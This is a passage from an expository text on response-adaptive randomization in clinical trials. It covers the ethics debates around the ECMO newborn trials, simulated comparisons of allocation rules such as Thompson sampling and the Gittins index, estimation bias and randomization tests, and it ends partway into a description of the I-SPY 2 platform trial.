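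The Michigan team had chosen the design to have at least a 95% chance of picking the better treatment when the survival rates differ by 40 percentage points or more. A more basic weakness is that it still picks a winner when the rates are equal, and half the time that winner is the new treatment. Ware and his colleague Michael Epstein therefore put its type I error rate at 50%. Berry (1989), in *Comment*, replied that this figure averages over results that might have occurred but did not, and that people should judge the evidence by the results that did. That seems fair, but with only one control patient, the conclusion still depends heavily on prior beliefs. Wei later calculated an exact one-sided p-value of 0.051 for the trial.

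### A limit of four deaths

The Harvard doctors decided they could not adopt ECMO on this evidence. Their patients had *persistent pulmonary hypertension of the newborn*, in which too little blood flows through the lungs to pick up oxygen. In 1982 and 1983, 11 of their 13 babies with a severe form of it had died on conventional care. If ECMO worked as well as its advocates believed, many babies might die on conventional care before an ordinary trial ended.

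Ware, the trial's statistician, worked out a design that limited total deaths to eight. Babies would enter in blocks of four, two on each treatment in random order, until either treatment had four deaths. Every later baby would get the other treatment until that treatment also had four deaths or had enough survivors to show that it was better.

To choose the limit on deaths, Ware assumed survival rates of 20% on conventional care and 80% on ECMO. With a one-sided type I error rate of 5%, a limit of three deaths per arm gave 55% power, four gave 77% and five gave 84%. A conventional trial with ten babies per arm would have had about 80% power. He rejected that design because eight or more of the ten babies on conventional care might die.

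The trial began in February 1986. If survival on conventional care had been 20%, four deaths would have been expected among about five babies, but there were four deaths among ten.

| Phase | Treatment | Babies | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized | Conventional care | 10 | 4 |
| Randomized | ECMO | 9 | 0 |
| ECMO only | ECMO | 20 | 1 |

For the 19 randomized babies, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The ECMO-only phase was meant to get below that threshold. Six babies had survived on conventional care before the fourth death in that group, and Ware calculated that ECMO would need 28 survivors before its own fourth death. If the treatments were equally good and both arms ran to four deaths, the chance that six or fewer of 34 survivors were on conventional care would be 4.7%. With 33 survivors it would be 5.2%, so 27 on ECMO would not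 have been enough. ECMO reached 28 survivors in the summer of 1988, and the trial ended. Because ECMO never reached its fourth death, Ware could report only that p was below 0.05.

This result depends on comparing babies from two different periods. Nobody told the doctors at first that randomization had ended, but they soon noticed that every baby was getting ECMO. Lin and Wei warned that this may have changed which babies the doctors enrolled. In the ECMO-only phase, 15 of the 20 babies had been born at other hospitals, compared with 9 of the 19 earlier babies. All four babies who died on conventional care had also come from other hospitals, so the later group was probably at higher risk, which would make ECMO look worse than it was.

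The bias could easily have gone the other way. Armitage and Coad (1989), in *Comment*, found the evidence for ECMO fairly convincing only because the later babies seemed to be sicker, and would otherwise have been "only moderately impressed". They thought a sudden change in assignment was more open to this kind of bias than a gradual one, because a change in the patients at the same moment can look like an effect of the treatment.

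Ware had used a large-sample approximation to conclude, with 95% confidence, that ECMO raised survival by at least 13.1 percentage points. Lin and Wei also recalculated this lower bound with an exact method and got 3.5 points, a correction Ware accepted.

The stopping rule was also flawed because it depended on the deaths on one arm, regardless of the results on the other. Berry imagined that four of the first six babies on conventional care had died, along with three of the first four on ECMO. All later babies would then get ECMO, even though conventional care had the better record. Enrolling babies in pairs, as in Chitgopekar's design, would prevent this by keeping the arms the same size, but the trial could still stop on weak evidence. Armitage and Coad would have had no ethical qualms about continuing to randomize after four deaths out of ten on one arm and two out of nine on the other.

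### Should the Harvard trial have taken place?

Berry thought the Harvard doctors should never have started the trial. They expected more babies to die on conventional care, and he did not accept that the knowledge gained could justify those deaths: "There should be no compromise here: Ethical concerns win." He would have told parents everything and let them choose. Most would have picked ECMO, and researchers could have compared the results with past patients. In the longer run, he wanted national patient registries to replace randomized trials of treatments for life-threatening conditions.

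Ware (1989) answered in *Rejoinder* that the doctors really were unsure. Some of the data his critics cited did not exist in 1986. By the end of 1985, a national registry of ECMO patients had only about 100 newborns, roughly half of them with this condition. Many treatments had also looked excellent without a control group and then failed in a randomized trial. Doctors can often tell which patients will do well, even when they cannot say how, and a registry does not record what they noticed.

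Richard Royall, who also thought the trial unethical, used Ware's own calculation to argue against him. Ware had started by giving equal probability to ECMO being better, equal or worse, and by treating every survival rate on conventional care as equally likely. After the 19 randomized babies, the probability that ECMO was better was 89%, which Ware argued made further randomization hard to defend. But the same starting assumptions give 90% after the ten babies assigned by urn in the Michigan trial, before the Harvard trial had enrolled anyone.

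Royall's comparison is awkward for Ware, but it depends heavily on its starting assumptions. Even without the Michigan control patient, nine ECMO survivors raise the probability from 33% to 73%. The calculation treats conventional survival rates of 20% and 90% as equally likely, so a run of successes makes ECMO look superior even with nothing to compare it to. Anyone who suspected that conventional care had improved would have had good reason to want more control patients.

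Others thought the randomization had ended too soon. After ten babies had entered the ECMO-only phase, the Harvard team asked two newborn specialists and two biostatisticians to review the trial. All four advised the team to resume randomization, because the deaths were not conclusive and ECMO might cause lasting harm. The team refused. The statistician Colin Begg also considered 19 patients too few. He admitted in his comment that he would choose ECMO for his own child even if only 7 out of 9 babies had survived with it, against 6 out of 10 without it. But he believed that medical research would collapse if everyone could act on such a preference.

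The critics also objected to how both trials obtained consent. The doctors randomized each baby first and asked for consent only if the baby was assigned to ECMO, so parents of babies on conventional care heard nothing about the trial. Berry called this unethical because it kept potentially lifesaving information from people who could use it. Ware replied that the hospitals would not have given these babies ECMO outside the trial, so telling the parents would only have added to their distress. He conceded that this was hard to reconcile with openness. His defense is also weak, because parents who knew about ECMO could have asked about other hospitals, although only the Harvard hospitals offered it in New England.

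Asking for consent after randomization can also bias a trial, as Elbourne, Field and Mugford (2002) note in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*. A doctor who already knows the assignment may not approach some parents, and only parents in one arm have the chance to refuse.

### The UK trial

In Britain, where few babies had received ECMO, doctors ran a much larger trial with fixed randomization. The trial enrolled 185 babies from 55 hospitals between 1993 and 1995 (UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group, 1996, *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*). A central telephone service assigned each baby to either transfer to one of five ECMO centers or continued conventional care, keeping the two groups similar in diagnosis and severity.

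Of the 93 babies assigned to ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional care. The relative risk was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.77, p = 0.0005). One additional baby survived for every three or four assigned to ECMO. The trial stopped enrolling in November 1995 on the advice of an independent committee that had been monitoring the results.

So Berry was right that ECMO was better, but the benefit was smaller than past records suggested. Based on those records, 10% to 20% of these babies would survive on conventional care, but 60% did in the Harvard trial and 41% in the UK trial. Survival among babies assigned to ECMO was also lower in the UK trial, at 68%. Some of the UK babies had to travel a long way, 16% of those assigned to ECMO never received it, and about a fifth had a hole in the diaphragm, a condition the Harvard trial had excluded.

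The UK doctors also followed the children long enough to test the fear that ECMO would save babies but leave them severely disabled. By age four, the risk of death or severe disability was still 38% lower in the ECMO group. Elbourne and colleagues caution that trials which stop early for success tend to overstate the benefit. They also reviewed all four newborn trials, including one of 28 babies in Syracuse, New York. The combined relative risk of dying before leaving the hospital was 0.44, but the UK trial carried nearly all the weight.

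### The price of a convincing answer

The table lists the deaths in each trial. The last column gives an estimate of how many babies on conventional care would have lived if their death rate had been as low as that of the babies on ECMO in the same trial.

| Trial | Deaths on conventional care | Deaths on ECMO | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 | 1 |
| Harvard | 4 of 10 | 1 of 29 | 4 |
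| UK | 54 of 92 | 30 of 93 | 24 |

The American trials look far better on this count, but they did not settle the question. The Michigan result convinced the team that produced it but not the Harvard doctors. The Harvard result increased demand for ECMO at the participating hospitals, while the four outside reviewers still wanted more evidence. ECMO spread quickly in the United States anyway. Macrae and Field (2016) write in *Our study 20 years on* that the poor quality of the two early American trials held it back elsewhere. Armitage and Coad had warned in 1989 that a trial which keeps patients away from the worse treatment may give such an imprecise estimate that doctors are slower to change their practice.

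Delaying an effective treatment also causes deaths. The UK trial enrolled more than 60 babies a year, and ECMO saved about one in four babies treated, so each year without it meant about 16 avoidable deaths among similar British babies. At that rate, about a year and a half of delay would cause as many deaths as a trial with 24 excess deaths.

A smaller trial might have settled the matter. At the survival rates seen in Britain, an equal split would need about 52 babies per arm for 80% power and would lead to about 14 excess deaths. That is fewer than the 24 in the British trial, but many more than the American designs allowed. Both American teams had planned for a very large difference in survival. With a difference of 26 points, a trial with only one or four deaths could not provide enough information, however the investigators assigned the babies.

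The Michigan trial also damaged the reputation of response-adaptive randomization. *The Bayesian Design of Adaptive Clinical Trials*, a 2021 review, notes that people still cite the trial to discourage use of the method. This is a little unfair, since most of the trouble came from starting with two balls in the urn and stopping after ten babies. Starting with more balls and requiring a minimum number of patients on each arm would have avoided it.

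### Does adaptive assignment ease the conflict?

When the tenth baby entered the Michigan trial, eight babies had survived on ECMO and the only one given conventional care had died. The tenth baby still had a 1/11 chance of being assigned to conventional care. Whether that chance was acceptable depends on what equipoise requires.

Sim distinguishes a strict and a looser reading of equipoise. On the strict reading, any result that favors one treatment ends equipoise immediately. By Royall's argument against merely lowering the odds of the other treatment, the doctors should then have given the tenth baby ECMO without randomizing. On the looser reading, called clinical equipoise, equipoise lasts as long as experts disagree. One death and eight survivals had not ended their disagreement, so the doctors could still have tossed a coin for the tenth baby.

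Neither reading calls for odds that change gradually, but Alex London offers a different rationale for them. As evidence comes in, some experts change their minds, and the odds of being assigned a treatment can represent a patient's chance of meeting a doctor who favors it. This explains why the odds might move gradually, but not why a trial should imitate the spread of medical opinion.

Ware saw the Harvard design as an improvement on this point. It balanced assignment while it was unclear which treatment was better and then stopped using conventional care, so there was no long period in which an occasional baby was assigned a treatment that looked much worse. But his rule would have kept assignment balanced even with three deaths on one arm and none on the other. The design made one large compromise instead of many small ones, at a point the doctors had chosen in advance.

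In *Are outcome-adaptive allocation trials ethical?*, Hey and Kimmelman (2015) addressed the broader claim that adaptive assignment respects equipoise and consent better because fewer patients get inferior care. They argued that it does not have this advantage in two-arm trials or early-phase research, and that equal randomization is the most efficient default. Berry still disagreed in 2025. Trialists who keep equal odds usually avoid the dilemma by not looking at the results as they come in, and he considers it unethical to avoid information for that purpose. His objection applies only partly to the UK trial, where the doctors kept the odds fixed but a separate committee looked at the results and had the trial stopped.

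The better argument for the urn is that it can reduce deaths among the babies as a group. If ECMO always worked and conventional care always failed, the Michigan urn would put an average of two of the first ten babies on conventional care, instead of five under equal allocation, preventing three deaths. Hey and Kimmelman's objection is weaker when the difference between treatments is that large. When the difference is closer to the one in the UK trial, the urn prevents far fewer deaths for the same number of babies, and a precise answer matters more.

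Some critics also find it unfair that patients who enroll late get better odds. The first Michigan baby had a 1/2 chance of conventional care and the tenth had 1/11. Christopher Palmer replies that medical progress means treating tomorrow's patients better than today's. Sim finds this unpersuasive because the designers of a trial choose its odds, whereas nobody chooses when medicine will advance. But the first baby had the same chance of ECMO as in a conventional trial, so the urn improved later babies' odds without worsening the first baby's. Adults with a slowly progressing illness might delay enrolling if they knew the odds would improve, but a newborn who may die within days cannot wait.

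Telling participants about the odds can reinforce a misunderstanding. Many already believe that a doctor chose their treatment because it suited them, a mistake known as the *therapeutic misconception*. Sim expects this to get worse when the odds change during the trial, because assignment then does favor whichever treatment seems to be working.

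## Allocation rules compared in one simulated trial

The ECMO trials used two adaptive designs on a few dozen babies. Statisticians simulate the same trial thousands of times to learn how a rule performs on average and how badly it can go wrong. Robertson and colleagues did this with the success rates used earlier, 0.25 on one arm and 0.35 on the other. They simulated each rule 10,000 times with 200 patients and 10,000 times with 654, the number that gives equal randomization 80% power. Each patient's result was known before the next patient arrived, and no trial stopped early.

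### How each rule chooses

Equal randomization here means a separate fair coin toss for each patient, so the groups are rarely exactly equal. With 200 patients, the split is 114 to 86 or more uneven in about one trial in 20.

In the earlier example, A had worked for three of four patients and B for one of four, so Thompson sampling assigned the next patient to A with probability 0.90.

In 2007, Peter Thall and Kyle Wathen proposed a damped version that reacts less strongly. If P is the probability that A is better, the next patient gets A with probability

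Pᶜ / (Pᶜ + (1 − P)ᶜ)

The rule is Thompson sampling when c = 1 and a fair coin toss when c = 0. With c = 1/2, the 90% in the example becomes 75%. Thall and Wathen also suggested raising c steadily from 0 to 1/2 over the trial. The ninth patient of 200 would then get A with probability 0.51, because eight results are too few to justify moving far from even odds.

The *doubly adaptive biased coin* works toward a target. After each result, the investigators estimate the share of patients that A ought to have, ρ, and compare it with the share x that A has had so far. The next patient gets A with probability

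ρ(ρ/x)ᵞ / [ρ(ρ/x)ᵞ + (1 − ρ)((1 − ρ)/(1 − x))ᵞ]

where γ controls how hard the coin pulls the trial back toward its target. Robertson and colleagues used the 2001 target described earlier, which minimizes expected failures for a given precision. Here it puts 54% of patients on the better arm. Suppose ρ is 0.54 and γ is 2. If half the patients so far have had A, the next one gets it with probability 0.62. If 58% have had A, the probability drops to 0.46.

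A larger γ keeps the trial closer to its target but makes the next assignment easier to guess. *Efficient Doubly Adaptive Biased Coin Designs for Multiple Treatments* (Zhang, 2026) splits the variance of A's final share into one part from the coin tosses and another from errors in estimating the target. These parts have weights of 1 and 2 when γ = 0, and 0.2 and 1.2 when γ = 2. The lowest weights any rule can reach are 0 and 1. An older design, ERADE, reaches that limit but is more predictable. Zhang proves that a new family of biased coins can reach it in large trials while staying as unpredictable as the target allows.

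### Dynamic programming and the Gittins index

The rules so far use only past results. The best plan would also take into account how much the next result could help later patients. *Dynamic programming* finds this plan by working backwards. The last patient should get whichever arm then has the higher expected success rate, because no later patient could benefit from the result. Once the last choice is settled for every possible history, the statistician can work out the best choice for the second-to-last patient, and so on back to the first.

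The number of histories grows quickly. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives a formula for the number of calculations. For 200 patients, it comes to about 63 million with two arms and about 80 billion with three. According to Robertson and colleagues' *Rejoinder* (2023) to comments on their review, a computer can now find the best next assignment in a two-arm trial of 1,200 patients in about ten minutes. Trials with several arms are still too hard to solve exactly.

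In 1974, Gittins and Jones found a shortcut for trials in which patients keep arriving forever and each success counts slightly less than one achieved with the previous patient. They proved that the doctor can give each arm a number based only on that arm's results and always use the arm with the highest number. This number, the *Gittins index*, is the success rate at which a fully understood treatment would be as attractive as the uncertain one.

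If a success counts 1% less with each successive patient, an untried arm has an index of 0.87, even though its expected success rate under a uniform prior is only 0.5. The doctor can keep using the arm if it turns out well and drop it if it doesn't, so the chance that it is good matters more than the chance that it is bad. One success raises the index to 0.91, and one failure lowers it to 0.70. An arm with one success and two failures has an index of 0.67, slightly above the 0.65 of an arm with five successes and five failures. The next patient should therefore get the less tested arm, even though its expected success rate is 0.4 and the other's is 0.5.

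In a trial of fixed length, this bonus for uncertainty should shrink as the end approaches. Villar and colleagues also tabulate the *Whittle index*, a version that accounts for the number of patients left. The index for an untried arm falls from 0.86 with 80 patients left to 0.5 for the last patient.

The Gittins rule is deterministic, so anyone who has seen the results so far can predict the next assignment. The *forward-looking Gittins index*, which Villar, Wason and Bowden proposed in another 2015 paper, randomizes the assignments. For each block of incoming patients, the statistician calculates how often the Gittins rule would choose each arm, averaged over the results that might occur during the block, and then randomly assigns the patients in those proportions.

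In the running example, A has a Gittins index of 0.85 and B has 0.58. The Gittins rule would switch to B only if A failed four times in a row. The chance of that is about 4%, and in a block of five, only the fifth patient could then get B. The average probability of getting A across the block is therefore 0.992, compared with 0.90 under Thompson sampling, so the Gittins rule is already very close to a firm decision after eight patients.

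### Successes and wrong turns

The table gives Robertson and colleagues' results. Imbalance is the number of patients on the better arm minus the number on the worse one. A trial leans the wrong way if the worse arm gets more patients than the better one by over 10% of the total, which means at least 111 of 200 patients, or 360 of 654, are on the worse arm.

| Rule | Mean successes, 200 patients | Mean imbalance | Leans the wrong way | Mean successes, 654 patients | Mean imbalance | Leans the wrong way |
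|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization | 60 | 0 | 6.9% | 196 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Doubly adaptive biased coin | 61 | 17 | 0.3% | 199 | 55 | 0.0% |
| Damped Thompson, c rising to 1/2 | 63 | 50 | 3.8% | 210 | 272 | 1.0% |
| Damped Thompson, c = 1/2 | 64 | 74 | 8.5% | 215 | 384 | 1.1% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 95 | 13.7% | 220 | 461 | 4.2% |
| Forward-looking Gittins, blocks of 5 | 66 | 114 | 11.1% | 222 | 511 | 5.4% |
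| All-knowing rule | 70 | 200 | 0% | 229 | 654 | 0% |

The mean number of successes follows from the mean imbalance. Each patient moved from the worse arm to the better one adds 0.1 expected successes, so an imbalance of 461 (about 230 patients moved) adds about 23. With 654 patients, Thompson sampling achieves about 70% of the improvement that would come from assigning every patient to the better arm. With 200 patients, it achieves only half, because much of the trial is over before the evidence is clear.

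The better arm succeeds only 35% of the time, so treatment fails for all of its first three patients in 27% of trials. An adaptive rule then sends few patients to that arm, so its low estimate of the arm's success rate can last a long time.

The percentages of trials that put more patients on the worse arm make equal randomization look worse than it is, because its imbalances are usually small. In the unluckiest 2.5% of 200-patient trials, equal randomization puts about 114 or more patients on the worse arm, while Thompson sampling puts 191 or more there. A split of 191 to 9 means about nine fewer successes than an even split. In the unluckiest 2.5% of 654-patient trials, the forward-looking Gittins index puts about 636 or more patients on the worse arm, which means about 31 fewer successes than an even split.

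These risks fall quickly as the difference between the treatments grows. With success rates of 0.25 and 0.45 and 200 patients, Thompson sampling assigns more patients to the worse treatment in 3.2% of trials. It averages 85 successes, compared with 70 for equal randomization and 90 for a rule that always assigns the better treatment.

### What the extra successes cost in power

Robertson and colleagues did not report power for these trials, but their average splits allow a rough estimate. If every 654-patient trial ended with its rule's average split, a two-sided test at the 5% level would have about 80% power under equal randomization or the biased coin, 74% under damped Thompson sampling with c rising to 1/2, 54% under Thompson sampling and 45% under the forward-looking Gittins index.

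To reach 80% power, the trial needs at least 148 patients on the worse treatment, however many receive the better one. Thompson sampling assigns only about 97 patients to the worse treatment, and adds them more slowly as the trial goes on.

Villar and colleagues simulated a trial of 148 patients, with success rates of 0.3 and 0.5 in the two arms, and measured power using a one-sided test at the 5% level. They used the damped version of Thompson sampling, with c rising to 1/2. "Follow the leader" always assigns the next patient to the arm with the higher expected success rate.

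| Rule | Share on the better arm | Mean successes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization | 50.1% | 59.2 | 80.9% |
| Damped Thompson | 68.5% | 64.9 | 79.5% |
| Follow the leader | 78.2% | 67.8 | 22.8% |
| Gittins index | 86.2% | 70.2 | 36.4% |
| All-knowing rule | 100% | 74.0 | – |

Damped Thompson sampling produced almost six more successes than equal randomization, with 1.4 percentage points less power. That figure understates the loss of power, because the test declared differences too easily under damped Thompson sampling, with a type I error rate of 6.6% compared with 5.2% under equal randomization. A properly calibrated test would have about 77% power at the same average split, which is still a fairly small loss.

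The Gittins index loses more than half the power but comes within four successes of the maximum. Despite its low power, it stopped using the better arm in only 0.35% of these trials, compared with 17% for following the leader. After an equal split of 148 patients, the worse arm would be ahead about 0.6% of the time. The Gittins index therefore finds the better treatment about as reliably as an equal split, but it leaves too few patients on the other arm to convince a skeptic. That may not matter to someone who only needs to choose a treatment, but it probably will to a regulator or a doctor at another hospital.

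That reliability depends on the difference being large. With success rates of 0.25 and 0.35 and 654 patients, Thompson sampling favors the worse arm in 4.2% of trials, whereas the worse arm comes out ahead in only about 0.25% of equally split trials. Thompson sampling produces about 24 more successes than an equal split during the trial, but if all later patients get the arm that the trial favored, its more frequent mistakes cancel that gain after roughly 6,000 of them. For a common disease, the extra successes in the trial are therefore a poor reason to choose Thompson sampling.

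The biased coin mostly avoids the loss of power. Zhu and colleagues compared rules by sizing each trial to have 80% power and then counting failures. This is fairer than fixing the number of patients, because it counts the failures among any extra patients a rule needs. With success rates of 0.2 and 0.35, equal randomization needs 219 patients and has 159 failures. The biased coin needs 210 patients and has 150 failures, and damped Thompson sampling needs 218 and has 152. A fixed 2:1 split in favor of the better arm needs 240 patients and has 168 failures, worse than equal randomization on both counts. However, the table gives no type I error rates, and a difference of a few patients could easily come from a test with a higher type I error rate.

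### The dispute

The best-known warning that adaptive allocation can favor the worse arm comes from Thall, Patricia Fox and Wathen. In simulations published in 2015 and 2016, they found that Thompson sampling had up to a 43% chance of putting over 20 more patients on the worse arm than on the better one, in trials of up to 200 patients. Thall had co-invented the damped rule, but he later advised anyone offered adaptive randomization for a comparative trial to "Just Say No".

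Robertson and colleagues reply that the 43% applies to one rule under particular conditions. In their simulations with 200 patients and a success rate of 0.25 on the worse arm, coin tossing was more likely to favor the worse arm than any adaptive rule once the better arm's success rate passed about 0.4. The risk is greatest when the treatments are nearly the same, and then a wrong assignment does little harm. This is a good answer for very small differences, but it is less convincing at success rates of 0.25 and 0.35, where the difference is large enough to matter to patients and Thompson sampling still favors the worse arm in one small trial out of seven.

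The biased coin and its relatives almost never lean the wrong way in the table. The *Rejoinder* concedes that the zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they seem. The target is 54% of patients on the better arm, so a trial that stays close to it cannot lean the wrong way by 10%. A lower threshold would have produced fewer zeros. Randomized play-the-winner also did well at the success rates in the main simulation, but it leaned the wrong way in 14.2% of 200-patient trials when the rates were 0.75 and 0.85.

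The biased coin is safe largely because it has so little effect, adding three successes to the 196 expected from equal randomization. The rules that help patients substantially are also the ones that can get stuck on the wrong treatment, so citing the biased coin's safety alongside Thompson sampling's successes would misrepresent both rules.

Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin argued against adaptive randomization on grounds of efficiency. In 2011, they simulated damped Thompson sampling and concluded that it offers participants modest benefits at best. Zhu and colleagues object that results from one rule cannot settle the value of the whole method. In a commentary published with their reply, Sofía Villar notes that Korn and Freidlin also allowed no early stopping, never let the control treatment be the better one, and assumed in some comparisons that better odds would not attract more patients.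 Leaving out cases where the control is better matters most when the alternative is a fixed unequal split, because a 2:1 split in favor of a new drug does harm when the drug is worse.

Michael Proschan and Scott Evans took the strongest position, arguing in 2020 that the method "causes numerous problems that more than offset any potential benefits". They emphasized that patients or care can change over time and that the results are hard to analyze with standard methods. In a 2023 *Comment* on the review by Robertson and colleagues, Alessandra Giovagnoli considers the arguments so far inconclusive. She finds some of the statistical reasoning incomplete or wrong and some of the simulations unconvincing.

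The critics seem right about undamped Thompson sampling in a trial with two arms and a modest difference between them. The practical guide *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials* similarly suggests that fixed or fairly restricted allocation may be preferable with two arms.

Trials with several arms are different, as Berry argued in his reply to Korn and Freidlin. Villar and colleagues simulated a trial of 423 patients with a control and three new treatments. One new treatment had a success rate of 0.5, and the other three arms had a rate of 0.3. Equal randomization produced 148 successes and 81% power, while damped Thompson sampling produced 172 successes and 88% power.

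Successes and power can rise together because the important comparison involves only the control and the best new treatment. Moving patients from the two useless drugs to the good one helps the patients and makes that comparison more precise. Villar and colleagues improved both figures further by reserving one patient in four for the control and using the Gittins index to allocate the rest, which gave 182 successes and 92% power. In the two-arm trial, by contrast, moving patients to the better arm shrinks the only group it can be compared with.

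Trial reports need to describe the allocation rule and its settings because so much depends on them, but many do not. *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials* (Wilson, Julious and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 trials. Robertson, Sverdlov and colleagues report in a 2026 editorial that 71% of those trials lacked clear details of how the investigators had carried out the statistics.

### Why the estimates are biased

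After an adaptive trial, the observed success rate on an arm tends to be lower than its true rate. An arm with unlucky early results gets few further patients, so its observed rate has little chance to recover, while an arm with lucky early results gets many more, and its observed rate moves back toward the true one.

Jack Bowden and Lorenzo Trippa gave an exact formula for this bias in 2017. Let N be the number of patients on an arm, p its true success rate and p̂ the observed one. Each patient on the arm succeeds with probability p, whatever earlier results led to the assignment, so the expected number of successes is pE(N). The number of successes also equals Np̂, and its expected value is E(N)E(p̂) + Cov(N, p̂). Setting the two equal gives

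E(p̂) − p = −Cov(N, p̂) / E(N)

When an arm receives more patients after better results, the covariance is positive, so the bias is negative. The bias shrinks as the expected number of patients on the arm grows.

For example, suppose an arm with a true success rate of 0.5 gets one patient, and gets a second only if treatment succeeds for the first. Half the time, treatment fails for the first patient and the observed rate is 0. A quarter of the time, it succeeds for both and the rate is 1. In the remaining quarter, the rate is 0.5. The average observed rate is therefore 0.375, which is 0.125 below the true rate even though every outcome is counted correctly. The covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of patients is 1.5, so the formula gives the same bias of −0.125.

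The worse arm usually has the larger bias because it gets fewer patients. In the two-arm trial of Villar and colleagues, the Gittins rule gave average observed rates of 0.228 and 0.496, against true rates of 0.3 and 0.5. The apparent benefit of the better treatment was therefore 27 percentage points instead of 20. Gentler rules cause much less bias. Robertson and colleagues report that it tends to be small for randomized play-the-winner without early stopping. Thall, Fox and Wathen attributed most of the bias in their own simulations to repeated comparisons that could stop the trial early.

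One remedy is *inverse probability weighting*, which divides each patient's result by the probability that the patient would be assigned to the arm they got. A patient assigned to B who had a 10% chance of getting it counts as ten patients on B, to account for similar patients who were assigned to A. The sum of B's weighted results, divided by the total number of patients in the trial, is an unbiased estimate of B's success rate.

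The method works only if every patient has some chance of getting each treatment, so it cannot correct the results of a trial that followed the Gittins rule exactly. It also becomes very noisy when those chances are small. In the earlier example of the forward-looking index, a patient on B would count as 126 patients. Setting a minimum probability for each arm limits these weights but sends more patients to the treatment that seems worse.

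### Tests that allow for the allocation rule

A significance test can still be invalid after the estimate is corrected. Standard tests work in large trials if each arm's share of patients settles at a fixed value strictly between 0 and 1. Robertson and colleagues report that 50 to 100 patients are enough for these tests to work with the biased coin. Thompson sampling doesn't meet the condition when one treatment is better, because the better arm's share keeps moving toward 1.

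A Bayesian analysis needs no correction for the allocation, since the posterior probability depends on the results, not on the rule that assigned the treatments. Regulators still usually want to know how often a useless drug would be judged effective under a given design. Designers can estimate this by simulating trials in which the treatments are equally good, then raise the threshold for success until false positives are rare enough. This guarantees a low false positive rate only for the success rates they simulated.

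A *randomization test* avoids that limitation. If the treatments had identical effects, each patient would have had the same result on either arm. The statistician therefore keeps the results fixed and reruns the allocation rule thousands of times. The p-value is the proportion of reruns with a difference at least as large as the one observed in the trial. About 15,000 reruns are enough to estimate even a very small p-value accurately.

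The Michigan ECMO trial is small enough to do this by hand. The urn assigned ten babies, and only the second died. The one-sided p-value is the probability that the urn would give ECMO to all nine survivors if the treatments made no difference. The urn would do this and give the second baby conventional care with probability 1/22, or about 0.045. It would give all ten babies ECMO with probability 2/110, or about 0.018. The p-value is the sum, 7/110, or about 0.064. Treating the trial's last two babies as though the urn had assigned them too gives 0.051, the figure Wei published.

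Randomization tests also remain valid if patients' prospects change during the trial, but they have lower power, especially when the assignment probabilities vary widely. If a rule would send nearly everyone to the winning arm after almost any promising start, a lopsided result is not very surprising even when the treatments are the same. A reweighted version of the standard test also controls type I error for normally distributed outcomes without simulation, but it can lose power too.

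*A Computational Method for Type I Error Rate Control* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2025) computes exact error rates for Neyman allocation, the power-maximizing rule whose severe false-positive problem came up earlier. Even with six patients assigned to each arm before adaptation began, a standard test aiming for 5% false positives produced about 15%, both with 50 patients and with 250. An exact test prevents this by adding up the probabilities of every possible result under the allocation rule actually used. Until recently, these computations were practical only for about 100 participants, but they are now possible for up to 1,000.

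Much of Neyman allocation's apparent advantage came from a test that was too lenient, and correcting the test removes most of the reason for using it. Baas and colleagues found that, with their best exact test, Neyman allocation gained at most about 2 percentage points of power over equal allocation with 50 patients, and about 0.3 points with 250. When the control treatment had a success rate of 1%, Neyman allocation lost as much as 20 points with 50 patients and 10 with 250.

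Choosing the allocation rule and the test together gave better results. A computer searched for the rule with the highest average power, subject to limits on false positives and a requirement that at least half the patients, on average, get the better treatment. Combined with an exact test, this rule had substantially more power than equal allocation and put more patients on the better treatment. But under a randomization test, rules of this kind had less power than the other adaptive rules in the comparison.

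## Adaptive randomization in I-SPY 2 and REMAP-CAP

The simulated trials were simpler than most real ones. A large trial may run for years, enroll patients who respond very differently to the same drug, and take months to produce each result. I-SPY 2 and REMAP-CAP used adaptive randomization despite these complications. I-SPY 2 was an American breast cancer trial that ran from 2010 to 2022, and REMAP-CAP is an international trial in intensive care. Both are *platform trials*, in which treatments enter and leave during the trial and several treatments share one control group.

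### Signatures in I-SPY 2

I-SPY 2 tested drugs that patients took alongside chemotherapy before surgery. Treatment succeeded if the patient had a *pathological complete response*, meaning no invasive cancer remained in the breast or lymph nodes at surgery.

A drug that works against one kind of breast cancer may do nothing against another, so the doctors sorted patients into eight subtypes using three tests with two results each. The tests showed whether the tumor had hormone receptors, whether it was positive for the growth receptor HER2, and how it scored on a 70-gene test called MammaPrint. Eight subtypes can be combined into 255 groups. The designers chose ten that might make sense as a drug's approved use, such as all HER2-positive tumors, and called them *signatures*.

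In I-SPY 2, one patient in five received the control treatment, according to *Neoadjuvant T-DM1/pertuzumab and paclitaxel/trastuzumab/pertuzumab for HER2+ breast cancer*. The others received experimental drugs, and were more likely to get drugs that had done well in similar patients. Suppose three drugs had probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of beating the control in a patient's subtype. If her chances of getting each drug were proportional to these, they would be 40%, 27% and 13%, with a 20% chance of getting the control. This method is close to Thompson sampling, but it sets separate probabilities for each subtype and a fixed share for the control. Berry, who designed the trial, explains that when only one drug was open to a subtype, half the patients with that subtype got the control.

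Patients' results weren't known until surgery, five or six months after treatment began. *Multi-platform biomarkers of response to an immune checkpoint inhibitor* describes how the trial used MRI scans at weeks 3 and 12 in the meantime. A statistical model used the change in tumor volume to estimate each waiting patient's chance of a complete response, and the statisticians updated the odds every month.

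### How neratinib graduated

For each drug and signature, the statisticians calculated the chance that the drug would beat the control in a future trial of 300 patients, half on each treatment. A drug *graduated* if this chance reached 85% in at least one signature. They dropped a drug if the chance fell below 10% in every signature. They stopped assigning patients to a drug once it reached its maximum number of patients.

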